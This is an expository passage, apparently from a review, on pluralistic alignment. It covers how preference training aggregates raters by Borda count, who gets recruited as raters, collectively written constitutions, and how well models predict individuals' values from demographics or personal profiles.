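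*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reviews several studies showing that the order of the options, their labels and small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. *GYROval* (2026) describes conflicting findings on how having to pick from a list affects a model's answers. After correcting for order and labels, one team found that models' choices became closer to random. Another found that cultural leanings get stronger when models can answer freely, and a third found little difference between the two formats.

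Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and different prompts, and their main results held. Researchers have also found, across many models and methods, that chat-trained models give less varied answers than people, so this finding is fairly reliable. Exact distances, and rankings of which country a model most resembles, are much less reliable.

### Three forms of pluralism

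Matching a poll is only one way for a model to represent many people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism, and Ruth would get a different kind of answer under each.

In **Overton pluralism**, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. Ruth would read the case for staying, for joining the start-up and perhaps for asking it to wait. Daniel would get the same text, and each would have to weigh the options alone.

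Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice can give a fringe view equal standing. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Covering many views is also different from being neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work in which models that covered more of the reasonable views tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. Covering many views may not require a large system, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do it.

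In **steerable pluralism**, the model adopts a particular perspective on request. It would probably advise Ruth to stay and Daniel to join the start-up if the prompt included their values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, so the Michigan system is an example. A developer still has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt.

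In **distributional pluralism**, the model gives each answer as often as the population does. This is useful for piloting a survey but a strange way to advise anyone. If 60% of people would stay in the secure job, Ruth would have a 40% chance of being told to join the start-up, for reasons unrelated to her. The model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. The developer must also choose a population, which is hard for a product that people use worldwide.

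The survey studies above measure distributional pluralism. A model with a perfect score would represent Americans or Koreans well as a group, but its advice to Ruth could still be wrong for her.

### Why pooling preferences doesn't produce an average

Ordinary preference training learns one reward per answer from all the raters together. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives more points to the options they rank higher, rather than by the average person's view.

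Suppose the raters see three replies to the job question:

- A: stay in the secure job.
- B: join the start-up once you have saved six months' pay.
- C: join the start-up now.

Sixty per cent of raters rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

| Reply | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average points |
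|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

B wins, although a majority put A first. A would also beat either of the other replies in a head-to-head vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example, in which red wins by 7 points to 6 although three out of five people prefer blue.

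The result follows from the formula that preference training normally uses, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each reply a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Training looks for the rewards that best reproduce the raters' choices. At the best fit, each reply's predicted wins add up to the same total as its actual wins. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, for a total of 1.2. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, for a total of 1.4. These totals are the Borda points, so the reply with more points gets the higher reward. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the formula predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A.

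B is a defensible choice if everyone has to get the same reply, because nobody ranks it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count favours broadly acceptable options like this, but also that adding similar options can change the winner. If the raters had seen only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, makes B the winner.

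Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to like B least and ranked the replies A, C, B, the scores would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so their favourite, A, would win.

Another problem is that comparisons record which reply someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a small annoyance but seriously harms the few who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving full weight to strong feelings would favour whoever holds the most extreme ones.

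Pooling does less damage when people's disagreements are like random noise that affects every reply equally, because the learned ranking then generally matches the ranking by average benefit. The disagreement over Ruth's question isn't random, because people who value security differ from people who value novelty in a consistent direction.

The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses, a reward model that can assign any reward to any answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that preference training respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and reports that reweighting the training data can enforce majority preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a similar fix for near-identical options.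 So developers have some choice over the voting rule, but every rule still gives Ruth and Daniel the same winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose at least detecting the disagreement. Their method learns a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could likewise treat a wide range of rewards as a sign that people disagree about the job question, and that the model should ask Ruth what she cares about before it advises her.

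### Who gets asked

The outcome of pooling also depends on whom the developer recruits as raters. In the example above, A wins only if more than two thirds of raters put it first. If 70% of the raters were cautious people, the developer would train a model that answers "stay", but if the raters matched the true 60%, the model would answer "save, then go". Recruitment may have had a similar effect on real models. Santurkar and colleagues found that people over 65 were among the groups that all nine models represented poorly, and almost none of the raters for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, were that age.

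*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links feedback on language models to the people who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who first described their values and how a model should behave. The participants then talked to 21 models, with up to four replying to each opening message, and rated the replies on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". They could choose any subject for some conversations, and for others the researchers asked them to raise something that reflected their values or that people around them would argue about.

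Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can check how a model's score would change with a different set of raters, which isn't possible with an ordinary dataset of pooled, anonymous judgements. Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they chose to talk about, but every topic attracted a varied mix of people. Kirk and colleagues conclude from their case studies that developers need to think carefully about who supplies the data.

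What developers ask participants also matters. The qualities participants called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. Kirk and colleagues think this may partly reflect the design of the task. Still, developers could end up with different models from the same participants, depending on whether they rely on people's stated principles or their ratings.

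PRISM's participants are far from representative of the world's population. They include groups chosen to match the British and American censuses, but overall they are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

### Letting the public write the rules

Another option is to ask people for rules instead of ratings. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, did this with 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative in age, gender, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which builds on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles called a "constitution".

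Participants read short statements about how a chatbot should behave, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", and voted to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers kept 275 of these statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive content and suggestions that training couldn't implement.

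The organisers didn't simply keep the statements with the most votes. A program sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted, and then multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement:

consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

The cut-off was about 0.72. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74 and passes. Now suppose one group contains two thirds of the participants. If 95% of that group agrees but only 40% of the other group does, the statement scores 0.38 and fails, even though about 77% of all participants support it.

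*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula only partly solves this problem. It protects a minority that is large and distinctive enough for the program to identify as a group, but people with unusual views who are scattered across both groups can still lose every vote.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. However, the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that such a measure is lacking for constitutions in general.

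The participants were also less representative than the headline suggests. The organisers couldn't balance the sample by race, and they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, after pilots with such people produced poor data. Those people had no influence on the rules, though they may one day use chatbots too.

Even with a perfect sample, this method would do little to settle Ruth's question. It selects principles that both groups accept, such as honesty and thoughtfulness, and leaves out whatever divides them. Most people can agree that a chatbot should describe the start-up's risks truthfully, but they disagree about how much security is worth giving up for novelty.

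### The case for the population level

Representing the population makes the most sense for rules that have to be the same for everyone. A model that will lie for one user but not for another is hard to trust, and some limits should hold whatever a user's values are. Personalisation can't set those limits, and the public arguably has a better claim to set them than a company's staff or its raters.

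Huang and colleagues support this with the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people will never agree on the true moral theory, but may accept principles that come from a fair procedure, even ones they would have voted against. In the American exercise, everyone had the same chance to vote and propose statements. Gabriel's argument is a good one for rules of conduct but weaker for personal advice, because Ruth has little reason to accept other people's priorities in a decision that mainly affects her.

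Shared rules also make it easier to hold a developer to account. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can read and debate a written constitution, whereas the choices of anonymous raters are opaque. If the model treats every user the same way, a journalist or regulator can test it from any account. With personalised answers, they would need to know each user's profile to tell whether bad advice came from the model or from the user's own scores.

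A population-level model is also better for privacy, because it needs a survey of a thousand or so volunteers but no information about Ruth. There is then no profile of her to leak, sell or use to influence her. Santurkar and colleagues warn that models which adapt to each user's views could also deepen polarisation and create echo chambers.

A developer could combine the two levels by having the public decide how far a model should adapt to its users. The public might be split on that too. When Kirk and colleagues asked the PRISM participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100, factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Alignment with values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides of that average.

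## Group labels or individual evidence: two prediction studies

A developer who wants a model to advise Ruth and Daniel differently needs information about each. Individual evidence, such as a questionnaire or a record of past answers, costs more to collect and is more intrusive than group labels such as age, gender and country. It is therefore worth collecting only if it reveals something the labels don't.

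Researchers can compare group labels with individual evidence by hiding some of a person's survey answers, giving a model either the person's group labels or their other answers, and counting how many hidden answers it predicts correctly. Predicting Ruth's answers is different from advising her well, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh compare the two kinds of information when models give advice. But if a model given 200 of Ruth's answers still can't predict the next one, it probably doesn't represent what she cares about accurately.

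### Two hundred answers from one person

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind from the World Values Survey, which other researchers had used to compare models with whole countries. They rewrote its questions and answer options as plain statements, such as "I worry about losing my job or not finding a job". Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, covers 93,279 people, with an average of 242 statements per person and up to 31 facts about each person's background, such as country, age and parents' education.

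The test has a simple format, which merges answers that point the same way, and a detailed format, which keeps them separate. In the simple format, worrying "very much" and worrying "a good deal" about losing a job count as the same statement. The researchers reserved 800 people for testing. For each person, a model read between 50 and 200 statements and then picked the most likely statement on 39 other questions, three from each of 13 topics. The team repeated this with three sets of 39 questions and averaged the results.

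The table shows how often the predictions were right. GPT-4o was one of the leading models at the time.

| Method of prediction | Simple format | Detailed format |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements | 60.6% | not reported |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
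| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small Llama model trained on the survey, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

In the simple format, GPT-4o predicted people's answers more accurately the more it knew about them. But a rule that gives everyone the most common answer to each question was right 65.0% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o was after reading 200 statements about a person. None of the ten models in the study beat that rule, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 64.7%.

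The statements did contain enough information to make much more accurate predictions. To predict one of Ruth's answers, the similarity method finds the 24 other respondents who share the most of her 200 known answers, and gives the answer most of them chose. Jiang and colleagues tried several group sizes and reported the best one, which makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. But even copying the single most similar person was right 69.8% of the time.

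These simple methods have an advantage over a chatbot because they use thousands of people's answers to the same question they are predicting. Nobody has such data for Ruth's job offer. The methods are still the right standard for any claim of individual insight. For example, a company's claim that its chatbot predicts users' values with 63% accuracy would be unimpressive, because the most common answer is right 65% of the time.

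The statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.7 points over having no information, about as much as the similarity method gained over predicting the most common answer (8.8 points). GPT-4o's main problem seems to be that it started with poor predictions of what people in general would say. Some of its gain may have come from correcting those predictions rather than from identifying what sets one person apart. For instance, a few dozen statements about religion and trust give a fair idea of which part of the world somebody lives in.

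Jiang and colleagues largely solved the problem by training a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict hidden answers, using 1,600 examples for each question. Its accuracy in the simple format rose from 54.3% to 74.7%. The similarity method reached only 70.4% when it searched 1,600 people instead of all of them, so the trained model made better use of limited data.

### What the statements helped with

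The gains varied widely by topic. With 200 statements, GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values rose from 37% to 73%, and on migration from 32% to 53%. On security, the topic that includes the question about losing a job, it rose only from 72% to 75%, and on economic values it didn't rise at all. Answers on some topics also helped considerably in predicting answers on others. Nine statements about religion raised accuracy on ethical questions from about 66% to 74%, close to the 78% that GPT-4o reached with all 200 statements.

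This suggests that a model could learn a lot about Ruth's moral views from a short conversation about her faith, but less about how she weighs a salary against a risk, which is what she wants advice on.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic information can't replace a precise description of someone's values. The simple-format results partly support this: 200 statements outperformed demographics by three points, and adding demographics to the statements didn't significantly improve the results. But 50 statements did no better than demographics alone, and in the detailed format, GPT-4o was five points more accurate with demographics than with 200 statements. So a model that only reads individual evidence in its prompt doesn't always predict better from it than from group labels, even when that evidence is richer.

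### Whose answers the models predicted well

The models were also better at predicting some groups than others. Jiang and colleagues measured this with a "value inequity index". For each characteristic, such as income, they calculated a model's accuracy within each group and took the standard deviation of those accuracies. The index is the average of these standard deviations, so a model that predicts every group equally well scores 0.

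GPT-4o had an index of 3.0. Its accuracy varied most between continents, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, compared with 4.1 for education, 3.4 for income and 0.5 for sex. Llama 3.1 70B had an index of 1.9 and almost the same overall accuracy, so a developer could choose a fairer model without giving up much accuracy.

Before training, the small Llama model was most accurate for people from Oceania and least accurate for South Americans. Training raised its accuracy by 18 points for South America and 13 for Oceania, and reduced its inequality index from 3.0 to 2.2. Some of the inequality comes from the data, though. Everyone in the Oceania sample lived in New Zealand, and their answers varied less than those from other continents, which makes them easier to predict.

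Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a system would serve a particular user. If Ruth lived in Peru, a model that did well on the test overall might still make wrong predictions about her, and neither she nor the developer would notice unless somebody checked the results for people like her.

### Compressing a person into a short text

Two hundred statements are clumsy to keep on file, and Ruth could hardly check what a model had concluded from them. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested whether a short text can hold most of the same information. In their method, a model infers a person's likely values from past ratings and lists them in ordinary language. This list, called a value profile, uses no questionnaire scores and doesn't follow Schwartz's theory.

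The system has two parts. The **encoder** is a language model that reads some of a person's past ratings and lists the values or beliefs that might explain them. The researchers told it to look for beliefs general enough to apply elsewhere and allowed it to speculate. The **decoder** is a second model, which reads this profile and a new item and gives a probability for each rating the person might choose. The researchers trained only the decoder, using half of the raters, and tested it on the other half, always on ratings that the encoder hadn't seen.

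To measure how much a profile helps, they trained one decoder with profiles and another with no information about the rater. They then compared how much probability each gave to the ratings people actually chose:

usable information = average of −ln p(without the profile) − average of −ln p(with the profile)

where p is the probability of the person's actual rating. Suppose Ruth rates a comment as offensive. If the decoder gave that rating a probability of 50% without her profile and 60% with it, the two terms are 0.69 and 0.51, and the profile supplied 0.18 units of information (called "nats"). A profile that made the decoder confident in the wrong answer would have a negative score. Unlike plain accuracy, this measure gives credit when a profile moves the probabilities in the right direction without changing the most likely answer.

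The researchers also measured the information in the past ratings by showing the decoder up to 32 of them instead of a profile. Dividing the profile's information by the information in those ratings gives the share that the profile kept when it compressed them. On one wave of the Pew polls, for example, the average loss was 0.987 without information, 0.870 with profiles and 0.829 with past ratings. The profiles therefore kept 0.117 of the 0.158 nats, or 74%.

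The table shows the results for the four large datasets as percentages of the information in the past ratings. The clusters column gives the results when the decoder was limited to the same eight profiles for everyone.

| Task | All demographics | Eight clusters | Individual profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in a US poll | 81% | 77% | 74% |
| Judging hate speech | 4% | 46% | 76% |
| Judging whether chatbot conversations are toxic | 2% | 93% | 71% |
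| Moral judgements from ValuePrism | none available | 23% | 94% |

Individual profiles kept over 70% of the information on all four. This is a good result for a few lines of text, but ValuePrism, where the profiles did best, contains no human raters. Sorensen and colleagues treated each of its values, rights and duties as if it were a person, so the encoder only had to work out something like "respect for life" from judgements based on that one value, which is easier than summarising a real person.

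The result also depends on a capable encoder. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's larger models in 2024, wrote the profiles in the table. When a much smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote the profiles, they kept 43% of the information on the poll and 18% on hate speech, and toxicity predictions were worse with them than with no profile.

Even the full set of past ratings helped only moderately, raising accuracy from 52% to 62% on the poll, from 71% to 76% on hate speech and from 72% to 77% on toxicity. A profile that keeps three quarters of this information is therefore still far from a complete description of a person.

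One clear advantage of a text profile over a list of ratings is that people can read and correct it. To check whether the predictions depend on the profiles' wording, Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings and asked which belonged together. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. If Ruth deleted a line about disliking risk, the predictions would probably change as she expected.

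### Clusters, between the group and the individual

Sorensen and colleagues also tested a level between group labels and individual profiles. Their program clusters people by how they judge things, without using their group labels. It starts with 100 randomly chosen profiles and uses the decoder to predict everyone's ratings from each profile. It then searches for a small set of profiles, such as eight, that predicts the ratings best when each person is matched to the closest fit. The program assigns a new user to the cluster whose profile best predicts the ratings they have already given.

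Eight clusters did about as well as individual profiles on the poll and somewhat better on the toxicity task. The individual profiles, though each was written for one person, probably did no better because the encoder sometimes had as few as two ratings to go on and produced inaccurate profiles, while the clustering program tested its profiles against people's actual ratings and kept those that worked.

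On the toxicity task, just two clusters kept 60% of the information. People in one were very tolerant of offensive language, and people in the other reacted strongly to open hostility. With four clusters, people of each gender, age, ethnicity, education level and country were spread almost evenly among them, so grouping people by any combination of these labels would not have found the clusters. On the poll, the clusters largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the program had no data on anyone's politics.

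For hate speech, eight clusters kept only 46% of the information, while individual profiles kept 76%. Either people disagree about hate speech in more varied ways, or the program failed to find the best clusters. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations.

A service could keep eight descriptions of how people approach decisions, one for each cluster of users. It could find the description that best fits Ruth's earlier answers and store only the number of that description for her. This would expose less about her than a personal profile. Her cluster would contain people who make similar choices, whatever their age or gender, so Daniel, who has the same background but different priorities, would be in a different one.

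We don't know whether eight clusters would be enough for career advice, because none of the large datasets covers personal decisions. The closest data in the study is a sample from PRISM, in which people chose between chatbot replies. Individual profiles raised accuracy on that sample from 57% to 60%, while eight clusters didn't raise it. But the sample had only about 8,000 ratings, and the differences could be due to chance. Even people's own past choices hardly helped the decoder on this task.

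### What newer models have changed

Both studies used models from 2024, which are now far behind the best. Tests of newer models show that simply putting information about the individual in the prompt still improves predictions only a little.

Given only demographics, newer models still haven't overtaken simple statistics. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, a person's demographics and asked them to predict that person's answers to the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The baseline was a lookup table of the usual answers from people with the same demographics. On the General Social Survey, Sonnet at best tied with the table at 58.9% accuracy. On the World Values Survey, Sonnet reached 27.7% at best, compared with 38.8% for the table. These scores are lower than in Jiang's test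 partly because many of the questions have long answer scales, but near misses didn't explain why Sonnet trailed the table.

A European test had a similar result. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared predictions by Qwen, a Chinese open model, with real answers to 42 questions in the European Social Survey. Within a country, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.027 with people's answers. A basic regression on age, gender, education, income and political leaning typically reached 0.21, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the same survey's data. Demographics therefore contain some information about individuals, but the model's predictions captured almost none of it.

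Richer evidence about a person improves predictions of their answers, but only slightly. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. They asked GPT-5.4 to predict the 2023 answers of 500 panel members. It was right 47.8% of the time with no information about the person, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 52.1% with those facts and a text summary of the person's past answers. Adding the past answers most relevant to each question raised accuracy to 53.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well. Both models were least accurate for people whose answers were unusual, for whom a personal profile would matter most.

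A larger study found an even smaller gain. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions to build "digital twins", models that imitate particular people. They then ran 19 new experiments on the same people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article.

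| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 past answers, including the demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. This measure rewards guesses near the middle, and even random answers scored 0.629. The correlation is more informative because it measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that also answer higher than other twins. Using a person's 500 answers gave a higher correlation than demographics alone, but at 0.197 it was still weak.

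Interviews produced the most encouraging result for individual evidence. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an experiment in which J. S. Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of interviews with more than 1,000 people and had it answer the General Social Survey for them. They divided the model's accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers when asked again. The model scored 0.83 with the interviews and 0.74 with demographics alone, a much bigger gap than in the Dutch or American twin studies. However, Peng and colleagues point out that the data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how far the interviews had already covered the survey's questions.

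Two-hour interviews may contain better evidence than survey answers, since people can explain what matters to them and why. Or the survey may have repeated things they had already said. If the first explanation is right, an adviser would learn more from asking Ruth to talk about her last few decisions than from giving her more multiple-choice questions.

Training looks like a more reliable way to use short records. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, first trained a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the model, on everyone's survey answers. They then kept the directions it had learned and fitted a small correction for each person:

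W_u = W₀ + s · U(Σ + C_u)Vᵀ

W₀ is the original weight matrix. U and V contain the directions that all users share, Σ determines how strongly the model uses each direction for the average person, and s sets the overall strength. Only C_u is specific to the individual user, and it adjusts those strengths. In a typical setting it has 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, compared with 524,288 for a separate adapter. Li and colleagues add another small personal term for habits that the shared directions don't capture.

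Their method needs only 20 to 40 answers per person and one or two minutes of training on a single chip, and it predicted unseen answers at least as well as separate adapters did. Like Jiang's trained Llama, it learns from other people how answers go together, so its predictions about Ruth don't rely only on her own few answers. But it needs many people's answers to the same questions, and developers don't yet have those for job offers.

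None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well use a long record better. It is unclear how much they have improved until someone runs Jiang's test on them, with the most common answer as a baseline.

### The stereotyping objection

Objections to group labels concern both accuracy and fairness. Jiang and colleagues object that someone has to choose the categories in advance, and that sorting people into them hides the differences within each one. Sorensen and colleagues argue that people can, to some extent, choose their values, but not the country or income bracket they are born into. It may therefore be fairer to represent Ruth by values she would endorse on reflection than by a group she did not choose.

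The poll results seem to count against this, because demographics predicted opinions better than individual profiles did. But nearly all of the demographics' predictive power came from labels that are themselves close to statements of values. Political ideology alone supplied 0.091 nats of information and party 0.069, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 each for sex and income. Knowing that Ruth calls herself a conservative would help a model predict her political views, because she has in effect already answered a question about them, while knowing that she is a woman would barely help.

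Language models also tend to give group labels too much weight. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers is explained by group membership, both for real people and for the people the models simulated. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models. The exaggeration appeared for nearly every combination of question and group, and was at least as strong in the more capable models as in the smallest one.

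That makes labels riskier in a prompt than in a table of statistics. A table would show at most a slight difference between women's and men's answers to Ruth's question, and it wouldn't determine how any one person would answer. A model given "woman, 34" may turn that slight difference into a firm assumption that the user can't easily notice.

Individual evidence reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A set of ratings can fit several explanations, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. If Ruth has turned down two risky jobs, a profile might say that she values security, when she actually disliked both employers. Peng and colleagues also found signs of stereotyping in twins that were given over 500 answers, so a model may rely on the demographics in a record even when it has better evidence.

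Collecting demographics is still useful for checking whether a system works equally well for everyone. Jiang and colleagues could measure the gaps between continents and income groups only because they knew where people lived and what they earned. A developer can use demographic labels for these checks and still leave them out of the prompt that shapes Ruth's advice.

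## Advice fitted to questionnaire scores: the 2026 Michigan study

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested personalised advice rather than predictions of survey answers. They gave language models the value profiles of real people, had the models advise each person on 132 dilemmas, and measured how closely the priorities in the advice matched the person's own. Their best method raised the average correlation from 0.13 to 0.52.

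### The people and the dilemmas

The profiles came from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans, who completed the 57-item PVQ through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Many of them had similar priorities, so the researchers picked 152 who differed as much as possible. For each of the nineteen values, they chose eight people who scored highest on that value. They also made sure to include people with a few dominant values and people who rated nearly all the values alike.

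This selection gives people with unusual values a fair share of the test, but the average results therefore don't describe the American public. Most people score well below their own average on power through resources, so those who put it first must be much rarer in the public than in this sample, where they are one in nineteen.

The researchers chose 132 pairs of values from different higher-order groups and had two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, write about a dozen first-person dilemmas for each pair, 1,501 in all. Each dilemma ends with an open question about what matters most and comes with two short replies, one for each value. In one, the narrator has won a six-month residency to make a series about street vendors, but three elderly neighbours rely on the narrator for medication deliveries, and a sister with newborn twins needs help with the late-evening feed. Three other models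 checked that the two sides conflicted and that a reasonable person could defend either.

For each pair, the researchers used ten stories to build their steering methods, one to tune them and one for the final test. With 132 test stories and 152 people, testing each personalised method required 20,064 answers.

Their finding that a quarter of personal advice requests involve a conflict between values is based on 92 personal advice requests in the WildChat sample, of which 23 met the definition of a conflict (95% confidence interval 17% to 35%). The definition is loose, because it counts any request in which two central values belong to different higher-order groups. A request for help finding a job that is both exciting and prestigious would count, although those goals are often compatible. On the other hand, the researchers looked only at opening messages, so they missed any conflict that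 came up later.

### Choosing two values for each question

Most of the nineteen values have no bearing on any given question. The researchers therefore had a language model rate each value's relevance as 0 (irrelevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 1 (central). Their program then calculates

s = u × r

where u is the person's centred score for a value and r is the value's relevance to the question. The two values with the highest s become the targets. If every value is irrelevant, as with a purely factual question, the model answers without any steering.

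Suppose Ruth mentions in her question about the start-up that she helps to support her parents. Four values might then be relevant:

| Value | Ruth's centred score (u) | Relevance (r) | Product (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | +1.1 | 1 | +1.1 |
| Caring | +0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Stimulation | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Power through resources | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

The targets are personal security and caring. A relevance of 0 would keep protecting nature out of the advice, even if it were Ruth's highest-scoring value at +1.4.

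The formula can select irrelevant values when fewer than two relevant values score above the person's average. If Ruth doesn't mention her parents, caring becomes irrelevant and its product falls to 0. Sixteen irrelevant values then tie for second place, ahead of stimulation at −0.6. Taken literally, the formula could have the model advise Ruth on the start-up as someone who cares strongly about protecting nature.

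The paper doesn't discuss this case. An appendix calls the targets "scenario-relevant values", which suggests that the program removes irrelevant values before it ranks the rest. But stimulation would then come second, and the model would be told that Ruth strongly values novelty, which she ranks below average. Accepting only values with a positive product would be safer, even if that sometimes leaves a single target.

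Negative scores cause another, smaller problem. Halving a negative score raises it, so a partly relevant value that Ruth scores at −1.0 (product −0.5) would outrank a central one that she scores at −0.6.

Both problems were probably rare in the study, because the judge models could mark up to five values on each side of a story, and most people would rate at least two of those above their own average. But a short question from a real user may raise only two or three values.

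A value's relevance to a dilemma is also the same for every user, although Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same dilemma can raise different values for different people. Daniel may see the start-up as a question of loyalty to his current colleagues, which a classifier with no information about him would miss.

### From target values to an answer

The simplest method puts the targets in the prompt, along with their definitions, a statement that the person "STRONGLY values" them, and an instruction to fit the recommendation to them. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values that the person rates below average, which for Ruth would be stimulation and power through resources, and instructs the model to give these less weight. The wording doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so Ruth's prompt would state that she "strongly" values caring, although a score of +0.8 counts only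 as "moderately" in the prompt that contains her full profile.

In every prompt, the researchers instruct the model to give a clear recommendation in two to four sentences and not to name the values. Ruth would be advised to keep her job, but she would not be told that the system had chosen this advice to suit her security score. The researchers warn that such advice could be unusually persuasive, and they recommend telling users about it.

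They chose to supply only relevant values because earlier work suggested that a full profile distracts models. They cite *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which compares how well reward models pick the answer a user would prefer when given about 200 statements of that user's values or only the relevant information. But the benchmark favours giving only the relevant information, because it includes only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always picked the right answer under that condition.

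The other two methods are activation steering and adapters. The researchers computed each steering vector from about 137 pairs of short replies and applied the two target vectors across a band of middle and late layers. They trained the adapters on full advice that GPT-4o expanded from the short replies, because adapters trained on the short replies produced answers that didn't address the trade-off. They tested both methods with and without the prompt.

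The method targets only two values and relies on Schwartz's circle to influence the rest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh assume that a vector for security also moves an answer towards neighbouring values, such as conformity, and away from opposite ones. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Steering Geometry*. They computed vectors for twenty values in Qwen3.5-9B and checked whether values closer together on the circle had more similar vectors. For vectors made by averaging differences in activations, the correlation between closeness and similarity was 0.46 in the base model but only 0.24 in the version trained to follow instructions.

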